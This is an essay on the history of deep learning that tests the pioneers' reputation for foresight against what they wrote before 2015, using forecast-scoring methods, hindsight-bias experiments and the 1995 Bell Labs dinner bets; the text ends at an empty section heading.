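# What deep learning pioneers predicted before 2015, compared with their later reputation for foresight

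## The pioneers and what they are said to have foreseen

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, computer programs that loosely imitate the wiring of the brain. Almost every prominent AI system of 2026 uses it. For much of the time between 1970 and 2012, most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end, but a small group of researchers kept working on them. That group now has a reputation for foresight. Journalists call its best-known members "godfathers", and some of them say they knew all along that neural networks would succeed.

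Nearly all of those recollections date from after the networks had succeeded. Testing the reputation means checking what the same people wrote and said before 2015 about when advances would come, which methods would work, and what the machines would be able to do.

### The people

"The pioneers" here means people who built or championed neural networks before 2012 and whose approach later succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton has argued for the approach longest. He began in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when people thought he was "just completely crazy", he told Communications of the ACM for its June 2019 profile *Neural Net Worth*. He spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and later also worked at Google. Yann LeCun did postdoctoral work in Hinton's laboratory, then moved to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he built networks that read handwritten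 cheques. He later led AI research at Facebook. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and was among the first to apply neural networks to language.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German researcher who spent most of his career in Switzerland, and his student Sepp Hochreiter published an influential design in 1997 for a neural network that could retain information for a long time. Prize committees have given him less recognition than they have given the other three. Ilya Sutskever is a generation younger. As Hinton's student, he helped build the network that led the field to take up deep learning in 2012, and he later co-founded OpenAI.

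Shane Legg is a borderline case because he made his name as a theorist of general intelligence, not through work on neural networks. He wrote a 2008 doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* and then co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He belongs in the comparison because he attached a probability to a year, which the others seldom did. In 2023, IBTimes UK reported in *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* that Legg stood by a forecast from his 2011 blog, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine about as intelligent as a human, by 2028. The *Shane Legg* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, an index to a widely read blog, includes a line from 2022 or later that praises his foresight, saying everyone except Legg was wrong about deep learning's "prospects & timing".

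### The technical terms

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, so a network can learn to recognise a cat without anyone writing down rules for doing so.

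Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's weights. The computer runs an example forward through the network and measures the error E between the output and the right answer. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much E would change if each weight w rose slightly (∂E/∂w). It moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with the next example.

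Several groups invented the procedure, as Hinton acknowledged to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast interview given after Hinton won his 2024 Nobel Prize. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that a network trained this way could develop its own internal description of the data. Hinton's example used 112 facts from family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network had to supply the second person. It was trained on 104 of the facts and tested on the other 8. It represented each person by six numbers, which came to stand for features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nobody had given it these categories.

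A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights and can recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. LeCun developed this design in the 1980s. A recurrent network handles a sequence such as speech or text one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The best-known kind is Schmidhuber and Hochreiter's long short-term memory network (LSTM).

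Most commercial uses of neural networks in the early 2010s relied on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data. An early example is the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski devised in 1983. Training adjusts its connections until the network, when left to run, tends to produce patterns like the examples. Predicting the next item in a sequence also counts as unsupervised learning, because the correct answer is already in the data. Language models assign probabilities to text, typically by predicting the next word or character in this way. Hinton now calls his family-tree network "a tiny language model", which is a fair description of the mechanism, but the phrase sounds much more significant because of the language models that came later.

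The main rival to neural networks in the 1990s was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two sets of labelled points. Its mathematics guarantees a single best answer, whereas critics feared that backpropagation, which starts from random weights, could get stuck at a mediocre one. Vladimir Vapnik, the chief inventor of support vector machines, worked alongside LeCun at Bell Labs. In 1995 he bet a dinner that nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks like the lab's by 2005.

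The fear that training would get stuck turned out to be exaggerated for large networks, but results at the time supported the sceptics. In remarks that appear in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, LeCun recalled that image collections then held only a few thousand training examples. Convolutional networks memorised these perfectly and then did much worse on new images than conventional vision systems.

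### From the perceptron to large language models

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969, and much of the field concluded that neural networks were nonsense. The 1986 work on backpropagation revived them, and the boom that followed was big enough for the US defence research agency DARPA to devote a major study to the subject in 1988. By the late 1990s interest had collapsed. Hinton later told VentureBeat that even in 2007, two papers on deep learning were considered too many for one conference. Then in October 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won the ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs. The Toronto network had an error rate of 15 or 16%, while the best rival systems were levelling off at about 25%. An answer counted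 as right if it was among a system's top five guesses. Computer vision switched to neural networks almost entirely within about a year. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2019, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. By then large language models, which most people first met in ChatGPT in late 2022, had taken neural networks well beyond perception. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

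### The reputation

The official citations give no credit for prediction. The ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, honoured the three men for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" (ACM, 2019). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), cited Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions". Someone can invent a method without knowing whether or when it will prove useful.

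Claims of foresight appear in the accounts published around the prizes. ACM's announcement of 27 March 2019 placed the three in a "small group who remained committed" to neural networks by the early 2000s, while others were sceptical. *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), published the same day by Facebook AI, LeCun's employer, traced the advances "directly to the intuitions" of their early careers. *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, published that day by Hinton's university, the University of Toronto, went further and said that none of the three was "the least bit surprised" when deep learning arrived. Both employers were celebrating a prize, so some generosity is to be expected. Three months later, *Neural Net Worth* called the three "academic heretics who turned out to be right". In the same article, Hinton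 advised young scientists to follow their intuitions if the intuitions are good, and added that if they are bad it doesn't matter what one does. The advice is funny, but it offers no way to tell beforehand whether one's intuitions are good.

The pioneers' own statements all come after the 2012 ImageNet result. The earliest is from a podcast that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio recorded at a machine learning conference in December 2014, which Robohub posted on 26 February 2015 (*Talking Machines*, 2015). Hinton said there that the three of them "all knew they were ultimately going to be the answer". The recording just predates 2015, but it was made two years after the ImageNet result, so his remark counts as a recollection. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a March 2015 account of the same conversation, also reports Hinton saying that they were all convinced and that it was "just a question of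 time", though he did not say how much time.

Bengio was less triumphant in that conversation. He remembered having to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, which did happen. His persistence despite those rejections, while the outcome was still uncertain, is better evidence of conviction than any later statement of that belief. In March 2019 Hinton again spoke for all three, telling the university that they had all believed neural networks "would win in the end".

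By 2022, ten years after ImageNet, the story of the pioneers' foresight was well established. Hinton told VentureBeat that "a bunch of us were convinced this had to be the future", and that they had shown "what we had believed all along was correct". LeCun recalled having "very little doubt" that techniques like those of the 1980s and 1990s would eventually prevail. In the heading above these remarks, VentureBeat wrote that the pioneers "knew a revolution was coming". It was presenting conviction as knowledge, although people who turn out to be wrong are convinced just as often.

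The three also did not form their judgements independently. LeCun had worked under Hinton and later hired Bengio at Bell Labs. From 2004 all three met regularly in a Canadian research programme that Hinton had set up. Friends easily come to agree, so a belief they share is weaker evidence than the same belief reached separately by strangers.

The later statements also include admissions that fit poorly with the pioneers' reputation for foresight. In a joint interview with Communications of the ACM in 2019, LeCun said he had been surprised "by how late the deep learning revolution was", and then by how fast it moved. Hinton told Mitchell, some time after the 2024 Nobel Prize, that in 1986 he and his colleagues "thought we'd solved everything". In his view they more or less had, and lacked only data and computing power, but they did not realise at the time that this was the main obstacle. He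 also credited Sutskever with seeing that backpropagation would "just kill ImageNet". Hinton said that LeCun had seen it too but could not persuade anyone in his laboratory to try, and that he himself "didn't really want to work on it".

The pioneers' reputation for foresight matters beyond the history of science because people now use it to weigh warnings about the future. On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on AI, and a week later KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) introduced him to radio listeners under that title. The National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a portrait from May, described his early belief in neural networks as "close to scientific heresy". It closed with his fear that AI may escape human control, and said that this "lands differently" coming from him. His warning may deserve that extra weight, but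 that depends on what he was right about.

Saying that someone saw deep learning coming combines four separate questions: which approach to AI would win; when it would win; which kind of network, training procedure and hardware it would use; and what the resulting machines could do. A prediction that an approach would win "in the end" gives no date. A researcher could also be right about neural networks in general but back the wrong way of training them, or expect machines that recognise photographs and be astonished, as Hinton was, when they learned to translate.

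## What counts as a forecast, and how a past one is scored

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a claim that something specific will happen by a stated time, ideally with a probability attached. "Banks will use neural networks to read cheques by 2000" is a forecast, but "Neural networks will win in the end" is not, because it gives no date or specific outcome, though it may be true and may take courage to say. The difference matters because people tend to give vague claims the credit that belongs to forecasts.

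### Bets, hopes, plans and conditions

A research bet is a decision about what to work on, and it can be sensible even when the researcher expects to fail. Suppose one line of work is certain to yield results worth 5 units, while neural networks have one chance in ten of yielding results worth 100. Neural networks are then worth 10 units on average, so a researcher might reasonably spend a career on them while believing that they will probably come to nothing. Decades of loyalty to neural networks therefore show that the pioneers took the idea seriously, but not whether they would have put its chances at 10% or 90%.

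A hope is weaker still, since it expresses only what someone wants. Plans and conditional claims are closer to forecasts. For example, "With a thousand times more computing power, these networks would work" is a claim about the world, but nobody can check it until the computing power exists, and it contains no estimate of when that will be.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) classifies predictions about AI in a similar way. Timelines and outcome predictions give a date for a milestone. Scenarios describe what would happen under certain conditions, for instance that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a particular method, such as scanning and simulating a human brain, will work if someone carries it out. The last category covers general statements about the field, including claims that an approach faces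 a fundamental obstacle. Most claims that neural networks would prevail are either plans or general statements.

Armstrong and Sotala count all of these as predictions because each one narrows what we should expect. They recommend reducing a vague statement to the part that observation could prove wrong. Some statements are already specific enough, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer would pass the Turing test, by imitating a human in conversation, by 2029. Schmidhuber, who wrote in 2007 of an "Omega point" in 2040, is one of their harder cases because a reader has to study the paper closely to work out what would count as one. They also warn against making a claim stronger or weaker while reducing it. It is tempting to strengthen the pioneers' claims, because anyone who has used ChatGPT can read it into an old sentence about networks learning the structure of language.

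### How dated predictions about AI have behaved

Armstrong and Sotala also tested forecasts that gave a date. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI about as capable as a human. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the year by which they put the chance at 50%.

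Experts' dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. It can arrive for the first time only once, so most of those dates must be wrong whenever it comes. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists and other non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient for the person who gives it, because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

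This is decent evidence that expertise added little, though not proof. Armstrong and Sotala concede that experts might still be more accurate even if they choose similar horizons, and a single author judged what vague predictions meant. The failed predictions are also few. The theoretical argument seems stronger to me than any small sample. People become good at forecasting when they get quick and clear feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI in 25 years gets no such feedback.

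They also distinguish progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Grind means steady work and money, and people can often estimate how long it will take. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. In 2012 nobody had a good way to estimate how long a proof would take. If neural networks mainly lacked computing power and data, as Hinton came to think, then their success depended largely on grind, and somebody could have tried to predict when it would come.

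### Documents and memories

The best evidence of what someone expected is a dated text in their own words. A press report from the time is the next best. Its date is reliable, but the journalist chose the quotation and may have dropped the qualifications. A later recollection is the weakest evidence, because by then the person knows what happened.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was, in experiments from 1975 that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the events ended. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one, so most of them received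 a false report. Everyone then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

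The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can easily affect a historian of AI in a similar way, making a neural network paper from 1989 look like an obvious signal and a hundred forgotten papers on other methods look like noise.

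Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This instruction hardly helped, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of students who didn't know it. In another experiment, students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was or how firmly they predicted it.

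The closest experiment to the pioneers' situation tested people's memory of their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall those probabilities, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

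The size of the shift is startling. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers for those events was

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability,

with both in per cent. An event that a student had originally given 20% would come back in memory at about 61%. The effect was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, where 57% of them erred in the expected direction, which could easily be chance. Many students also missed the second session, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the direction.

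Later research mostly supports hindsight bias, but replications of Fischhoff's original design have had mixed results. The review *Hindsight bias* (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, in areas including labour disputes and medical diagnoses. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025.

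None of this implies that Hinton or LeCun invented their old convictions. People remember what they gave their careers to, whereas a student who wrote down a number about Nixon had little reason to remember it. But people are bad at remembering how sure they were, 60% or 95%, and how soon they expected success, in five years or thirty. A claim to foresight needs exactly those details. Fischhoff noted that it is flattering to believe one knew all along, so recollections that do not flatter deserve more weight. Hinton's admission that in 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had solved everything is therefore more informative than his statements that they were sure to be right.

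### Scoring a forecast

The commonest way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the result, then average over all N forecasts:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. Here are two imaginary forecasters who in 1990 considered three claims about the year 2000.

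| Claim about 2000 | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks use neural networks to read cheques | Yes | 90%, scores 0.01 | 100%, scores 0 |
| A neural network transcribes casual conversation as well as a typist | No | 60%, scores 0.36 | 100%, scores 1 |
| A neural network translates novels as well as a professional | No | 20%, scores 0.04 | 0%, scores 0 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.33 |

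Both forecasters favored the correct outcome on two of the three claims. The more confident one still scored worse than someone who gave every claim a 50% chance, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes even one confident mistake.

The score also encourages honesty. If someone believes an event has probability q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so overstating or understating their confidence makes their expected score worse.

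A single forecast reveals very little about a forecaster's skill. Fischhoff asked who could refute a claim that nuclear war in the 1960s had had a 7% chance, or a 98.6% chance. The absence of a war ruled out only an estimate of 100%. Legg's 50% forecast for artificial general intelligence by 2028 is an extreme case, because its Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not the technology arrives by then. Skill can be measured only over many forecasts, and the pioneers left few numerical ones.

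A prediction with a date can turn out false even if it gives no probability. Without a date, a prediction that neural networks will succeed can only be true or pending, because its believers can always say that success hasn't come yet. Anyone who scores only the settled cases will therefore find that undated optimists have a perfect record. Undated predictions that a rival approach will succeed are protected in the same way.

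Undated claims can still be useful. In 1995 it would have helped to know that neural networks would eventually beat the alternatives, even without knowing when. Someone who said so against the majority deserves credit, but only for getting the direction right.

### Two bets over dinner

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vapnik, two researchers at Bell Labs, made two bets and wrote down the terms on which they could lose, which almost nobody else in the field did. The stake was a dinner, and LeCun was the witness. Jackel headed the group in which LeCun built his networks, and Vapnik, the support vector machine theorist, worked there too. Isabelle Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembered the group, which also included Bengio, as a "very stimulating and competitive environment".

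Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained on large collections of data worked as well as they did. The explanation had to include clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that this would not happen, but he would still win if he found the explanation himself. In a second bet, also for a dinner, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and Jackel bet against him.

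A bound, in this setting, is a guarantee about examples that the network has not seen. Any network can look good on its training data by memorising it. Learning theory tries to prove statements of the form

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty,

where the penalty grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as the number of training examples rises. The conditions say when the guarantee applies. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, compared two strategies that follow from this way of thinking and illustrated them by recognising handwritten zip codes. One strategy picks whichever function makes the fewest errors in training, and the other also takes the penalty into account. The trouble with big networks was that they were so flexible that the penalty could swamp everything else. A guarantee that the error rate will not exceed 100%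 is true but useless.

Jackel lost this bet by a wide margin. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, theorists were still looking in 2016 for bounds that would explain why deep networks work on new examples, and a paper published that year by Zhang and colleagues destroyed their optimism about the search. LeCun, who had witnessed the bet, later defended working without such a theory. In *Yann Response* he compared insisting on methods with good theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. That is a reasonable defence of the networks, but it doesn't change the score, because Jackel had bet on the theory.

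Vapnik lost the other bet, though its wording gave him some room to argue. He would lose if even one person in their right mind was still using the networks in question in 2005. LeCun's cheque-reading system used such networks, and Active Archives, in a note adapted from Wikipedia, says it read over 10% of all US cheques in the late 1990s and early 2000s. That doesn't quite establish what banks were running in 2005, but LeCun and his allies were still working on such networks then. Vapnik could still have argued that they were not in their right minds, so the bet should have left that phrase out or at least named a judge.

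The ImageNet victory in 2012 has no bearing on this result. If everyone had stopped using neural networks in 2005 and started again seven years later, Vapnik would still have won his dinner. He was also close to right about academic fashion, and would have won if he had bet only that most of his colleagues would lose interest. LeCun complained in *Yann Response* that machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes them as a backwater by 2008.

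Each man therefore won one dinner. The stakes also give a rough estimate of confidence. Both sides staked a dinner, so the odds were even, and anyone betting to win should have thought his side more than 50% likely. On that assumption, each man's Brier score was worse than 0.25 for the forecast he proposed and better than 0.25 for the one he bet against. But colleagues also bet for fun, and two bets are far too few to rank anybody.

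Hinton showed the bets to students in a 2012 lecture and told them that both men had been wrong. Each man's own forecast did fail. But by Hinton's own description Vapnik had bet against Jackel's forecast, and he was right that nobody would produce the theory by 2000. Jackel was right that people would go on using the networks. Neither bet addressed Hinton's explanation that the real obstacle to neural networks had been a practical one, a shortage of computing power and data, though that explanation may well be correct.

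Later versions leave out even more of the story. The blogger darktonystark, in *Support Vector Machines*, recounts that Vapnik bet that nobody would be using neural networks by 2005 and lost. This account omits Jackel, the bet that Vapnik won, and the restriction of the lost bet to networks like those of 1995.

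## The claim that neural networks would win, made without a date

Jackel and Vapnik were unusual in naming years. Between 1986 and 2011, the pioneers mostly said only that an approach would succeed eventually. As precisely as their texts allow, they claimed that networks that learn several layers of features would beat systems with hand-designed features. A feature is any property of the raw data that helps with a task, such as a vertical stroke in a picture of a digit. In most vision and speech systems of the time, engineers chose the features, and the system learned only how much each one should count.

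### From the 1986 paper to the cheque reader

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, makes no prediction about the future of AI. It claims only that a "general purpose and relatively simple procedure" could build useful internal features, and supports this with small demonstrations. In one, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so the network needs hidden units between input and output. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it had found a solution with two hidden units. Each gave mirror-image positions equal and opposite weights, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. In the paper's version of the family-tree test, the network trained on 100 of 104 facts and got the other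 four right.

Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that their learning procedure might not find the best weights. In their experience it "very rarely" settled on much worse ones, and a few extra connections usually let it avoid them. They also said it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Plaut and Hinton (1987) were similarly careful about speech. They thought it "plausible" to train networks on tasks that had recently been too ambitious, then discussed the remaining problems. Hinton later recalled thinking in 1986 that he and his colleagues had solved everything. If he remembered correctly, little of that confidence appeared in print, perhaps because journals discourage it.

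*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a mid-1990s paper by LeCun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues, tested several methods on 10,000 handwritten digits. Both parties to the dinner bets were coauthors. After a sentence about speed and memory, not accuracy, the paper predicts that the neural networks' "advantage will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". A support vector machine had to store thousands of training examples and compare each new digit with them, whereas a trained network did not need to keep its examples. LeCun and Vapnik were therefore agreeing that networks would run faster and use less memory, which is a much weaker claim than that they would win.

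LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, went further. Their main message was that better systems come from "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". They also gave a formula for the penalty that flexible systems pay on new examples, which helps to explain why they cared so much about data:

test error − training error ≈ k (h/P)^α

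P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the system (its flexibility), k is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. If the training set grows in proportion to the network, h/P stays the same and so does the gap between training and test error. The bigger network makes fewer errors in training, so it also makes fewer on the test set. The same reasoning applied to support vector machines, which also learned from raw pixels in these tests, so the formula gave no reason to expect neural networks in particular to win.

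### The case against shallow learning

The pioneers made their fullest argument for neural networks over the alternatives in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007). Borrowing an idea from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun divided researchers' strategies into three. "Defeatism" meant designing features by hand for each new task. "Denial" meant trusting that a standard support vector machine could learn anything because theorems showed that it could approximate any function. "Optimism" meant looking for a method that, with as little hand-made knowledge as possible, would learn most of the tasks animals and people can do, including vision, hearing, planning, reasoning and understanding language.

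Their technical target was the kernel machine, the family to which support vector machines belong. It computes

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where x is the new example, the xᵢ are stored training examples, K measures how similar two examples are, and learning sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. With the usual choice of K, only stored examples close to x have much influence. Bengio and LeCun said that one could call such machines "little more than souped-up template matchers".

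Template matching fails when the right answer changes often between neighbouring examples. Parity, one of Bengio and LeCun's test cases, is an extreme case of this. Take a row of n switches and ask whether an odd number of them are on. Flipping any one switch reverses the answer, so the most similar rows all have the opposite answer. A shallow system that lists every odd pattern needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, or 524,288 for twenty switches. A deep system can combine two switches, combine the result with a third, and so on, which takes 19 steps for the same twenty switches. Bengio and LeCun argued that photographs cause similar trouble, because moving or turning an object changes most of the pixels while the object stays the same.

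They backed the argument with an experiment on pictures of 50 toys, such as animals, trucks and planes, using half the toys for training and half for testing. The harder version had 291,600 training examples, in which the toys varied in position, size and lighting against cluttered backgrounds. The support vector machine got 43.3% of the test examples wrong, against 7.2% for a convolutional network. When they replaced the network's last layer with a support vector machine, the error fell to 5.9%, so the learned features seem to have made most of the difference.

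The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because the support vector machine received raw pixels, while engineers normally gave it features they had designed. Bengio and LeCun accepted that such features would help, but objected that designing them took human labour. Their result therefore shows that learned features beat raw pixels. It leaves open whether learned features beat good hand-designed ones, the question on which most of the field disagreed with them.

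The boldest versions of the claim are in lecture slides. Bengio (2007) told a summer school that "Abstractions MUST be LEARNT", since nobody could supply them all by hand. LeCun (2007) called training "Deep Belief Networks" "a necessary step" towards solving vision and perception in general. Hinton had introduced these networks, one kind of deep network, the year before. Taken literally, LeCun's claim was too strong, because the network that won ImageNet was of a different kind, but he may have been using the term loosely to mean deep networks in general.

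The same people were much less sure that they knew how to make deep networks work. LeCun (2006) asked on a slide whether anyone had solved the problem of training them, and answered "NO!" Bengio and LeCun ended their 2007 chapter by saying that research on deep networks was "in its infancy" and that better training methods "remain to be discovered". They were confident that shallow methods would fail at AI but only hopeful that deep ones would succeed, a difference that later accounts tend to blur.

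### What the view cost around 2000

The best-known evidence of how unpopular neural networks had become is in a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They wrote that networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had then fallen out of favour. They also reported that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference later renamed NeurIPS, had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while mentioning support vector machines there was positively correlated.

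This is second-hand, Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and a correlation doesn't prove prejudice. Perhaps the weaker researchers were the ones still submitting neural network papers, or reviewers were tired of small variations on a familiar method. Simard had also worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so he was hardly neutral. Still, he and his colleagues published the claim three years later, when others who had been at the conference could have contradicted it, and it fits Bengio's memory of students who feared rejection. It is better evidence than anything the pioneers said after 2012 about having been outcasts.

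Simard and colleagues also said that one reason for the decline was that people thought training a network took "arcane black magic". In response, they used a simple convolutional network and made more training data by warping each digit slightly, as an unsteady hand might. The error rate fell to 0.4%, the best result they knew of on that collection of digits. So around 2000 a researcher could hold the record on a standard test with a neural network and still have good reason to leave the method out of the paper's title.

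Neural networks fared better outside the conferences. Bengio and LeCun noted in 2007 that banks and makers of tablet computers used convolutional networks. The neural network and support vector machine camps weren't always opposed, either. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an undated AT&T abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and other colleagues, describes both methods as successes.

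### Who blamed slow computers and small datasets, and when

In the 2012 lecture where he showed the bets, Hinton told students that the popular explanation for the decline, that backpropagation couldn't make use of many layers, was largely wrong. He blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights that were too small. He gave this diagnosis in the year of the ImageNet victory, so it could easily be hindsight if the pioneers hadn't offered it earlier.

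The Bell Labs group had said something similar long before. In their mid-1990s comparison, LeCun and Jackel's team wrote that their earlier collection of about 7,000 digits had soon left them "starved for training data". They explained that better computers make larger networks feasible, and that larger networks need more examples. Nobody had considered building their newest network five years earlier, they said, because it would have taken months to train and needed more data than anyone had. Simard and colleagues agreed in 2003. They thought that 60,000 digits were too few for most methods, and that some of the black magic had been a way of coping with slow machines.

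Hinton's own earlier statements are more mixed. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) trained deep networks to compress and reconstruct data. They wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that this would work given fast enough computers, big enough datasets and good enough starting weights, and that all three conditions now held. So Hinton did name computing power and data before 2012, but as problems already solved, at least for this task. He and Salakhutdinov presented a way to find the starting weights as their new contribution.

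Hinton's 2007 NIPS tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*, had a slide headed "What is wrong with back-propagation?" It listed three problems: the method needed labelled data when almost all data is unlabelled, it was very slow in networks with many layers, and it could get stuck. According to the tutorial's abstract, networks that first learned from large unlabelled collections would then do excellently on "small, labeled datasets". Hinton recommended the same approach that year in *Learning multiple layers of representation*. He was right that labels were scarce, but he expected to get round the shortage rather than collect hundreds of times more labels. In 2012 his students won with a very large labelled collection that somebody else had built.

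The pioneers' prediction that neural networks would win came true partly through the work of Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had not made it. Understanding AI reports that she was hardly thinking about neural networks when she created ImageNet. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she recalled that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data".

None of the early texts gave a figure for how much more computing power the networks needed, which would have made it possible to date the prediction. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had become 1.5 orders of magnitude faster in eight years, or about 32 times, which is one doubling every 19 months. At this rate a thousandfold gain takes 16 years, so anyone who had known in 1995 that networks needed a thousand times more power could have predicted 2011. We know the factor now, but for all anyone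 knew in 1995, it could have been ten or a million.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, written several years after ImageNet, LeCun blamed the lost years on his colleagues' attachment to theory. They had ignored "ample empirical evidence" that neural networks worked, he wrote, because nobody could prove that training would reach a good answer. He pointed out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. His explanation fits poorly with Hinton's. If computers were thousands of times too slow for networks to work well, the evidence can't have been all that ample. Each seems right about a different kind of task. Networks were already excellent at recognizing digits, and LeCun could reasonably complain that people overlooked this, but they had achieved little on ordinary photographs.

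### Right for the wrong reason?

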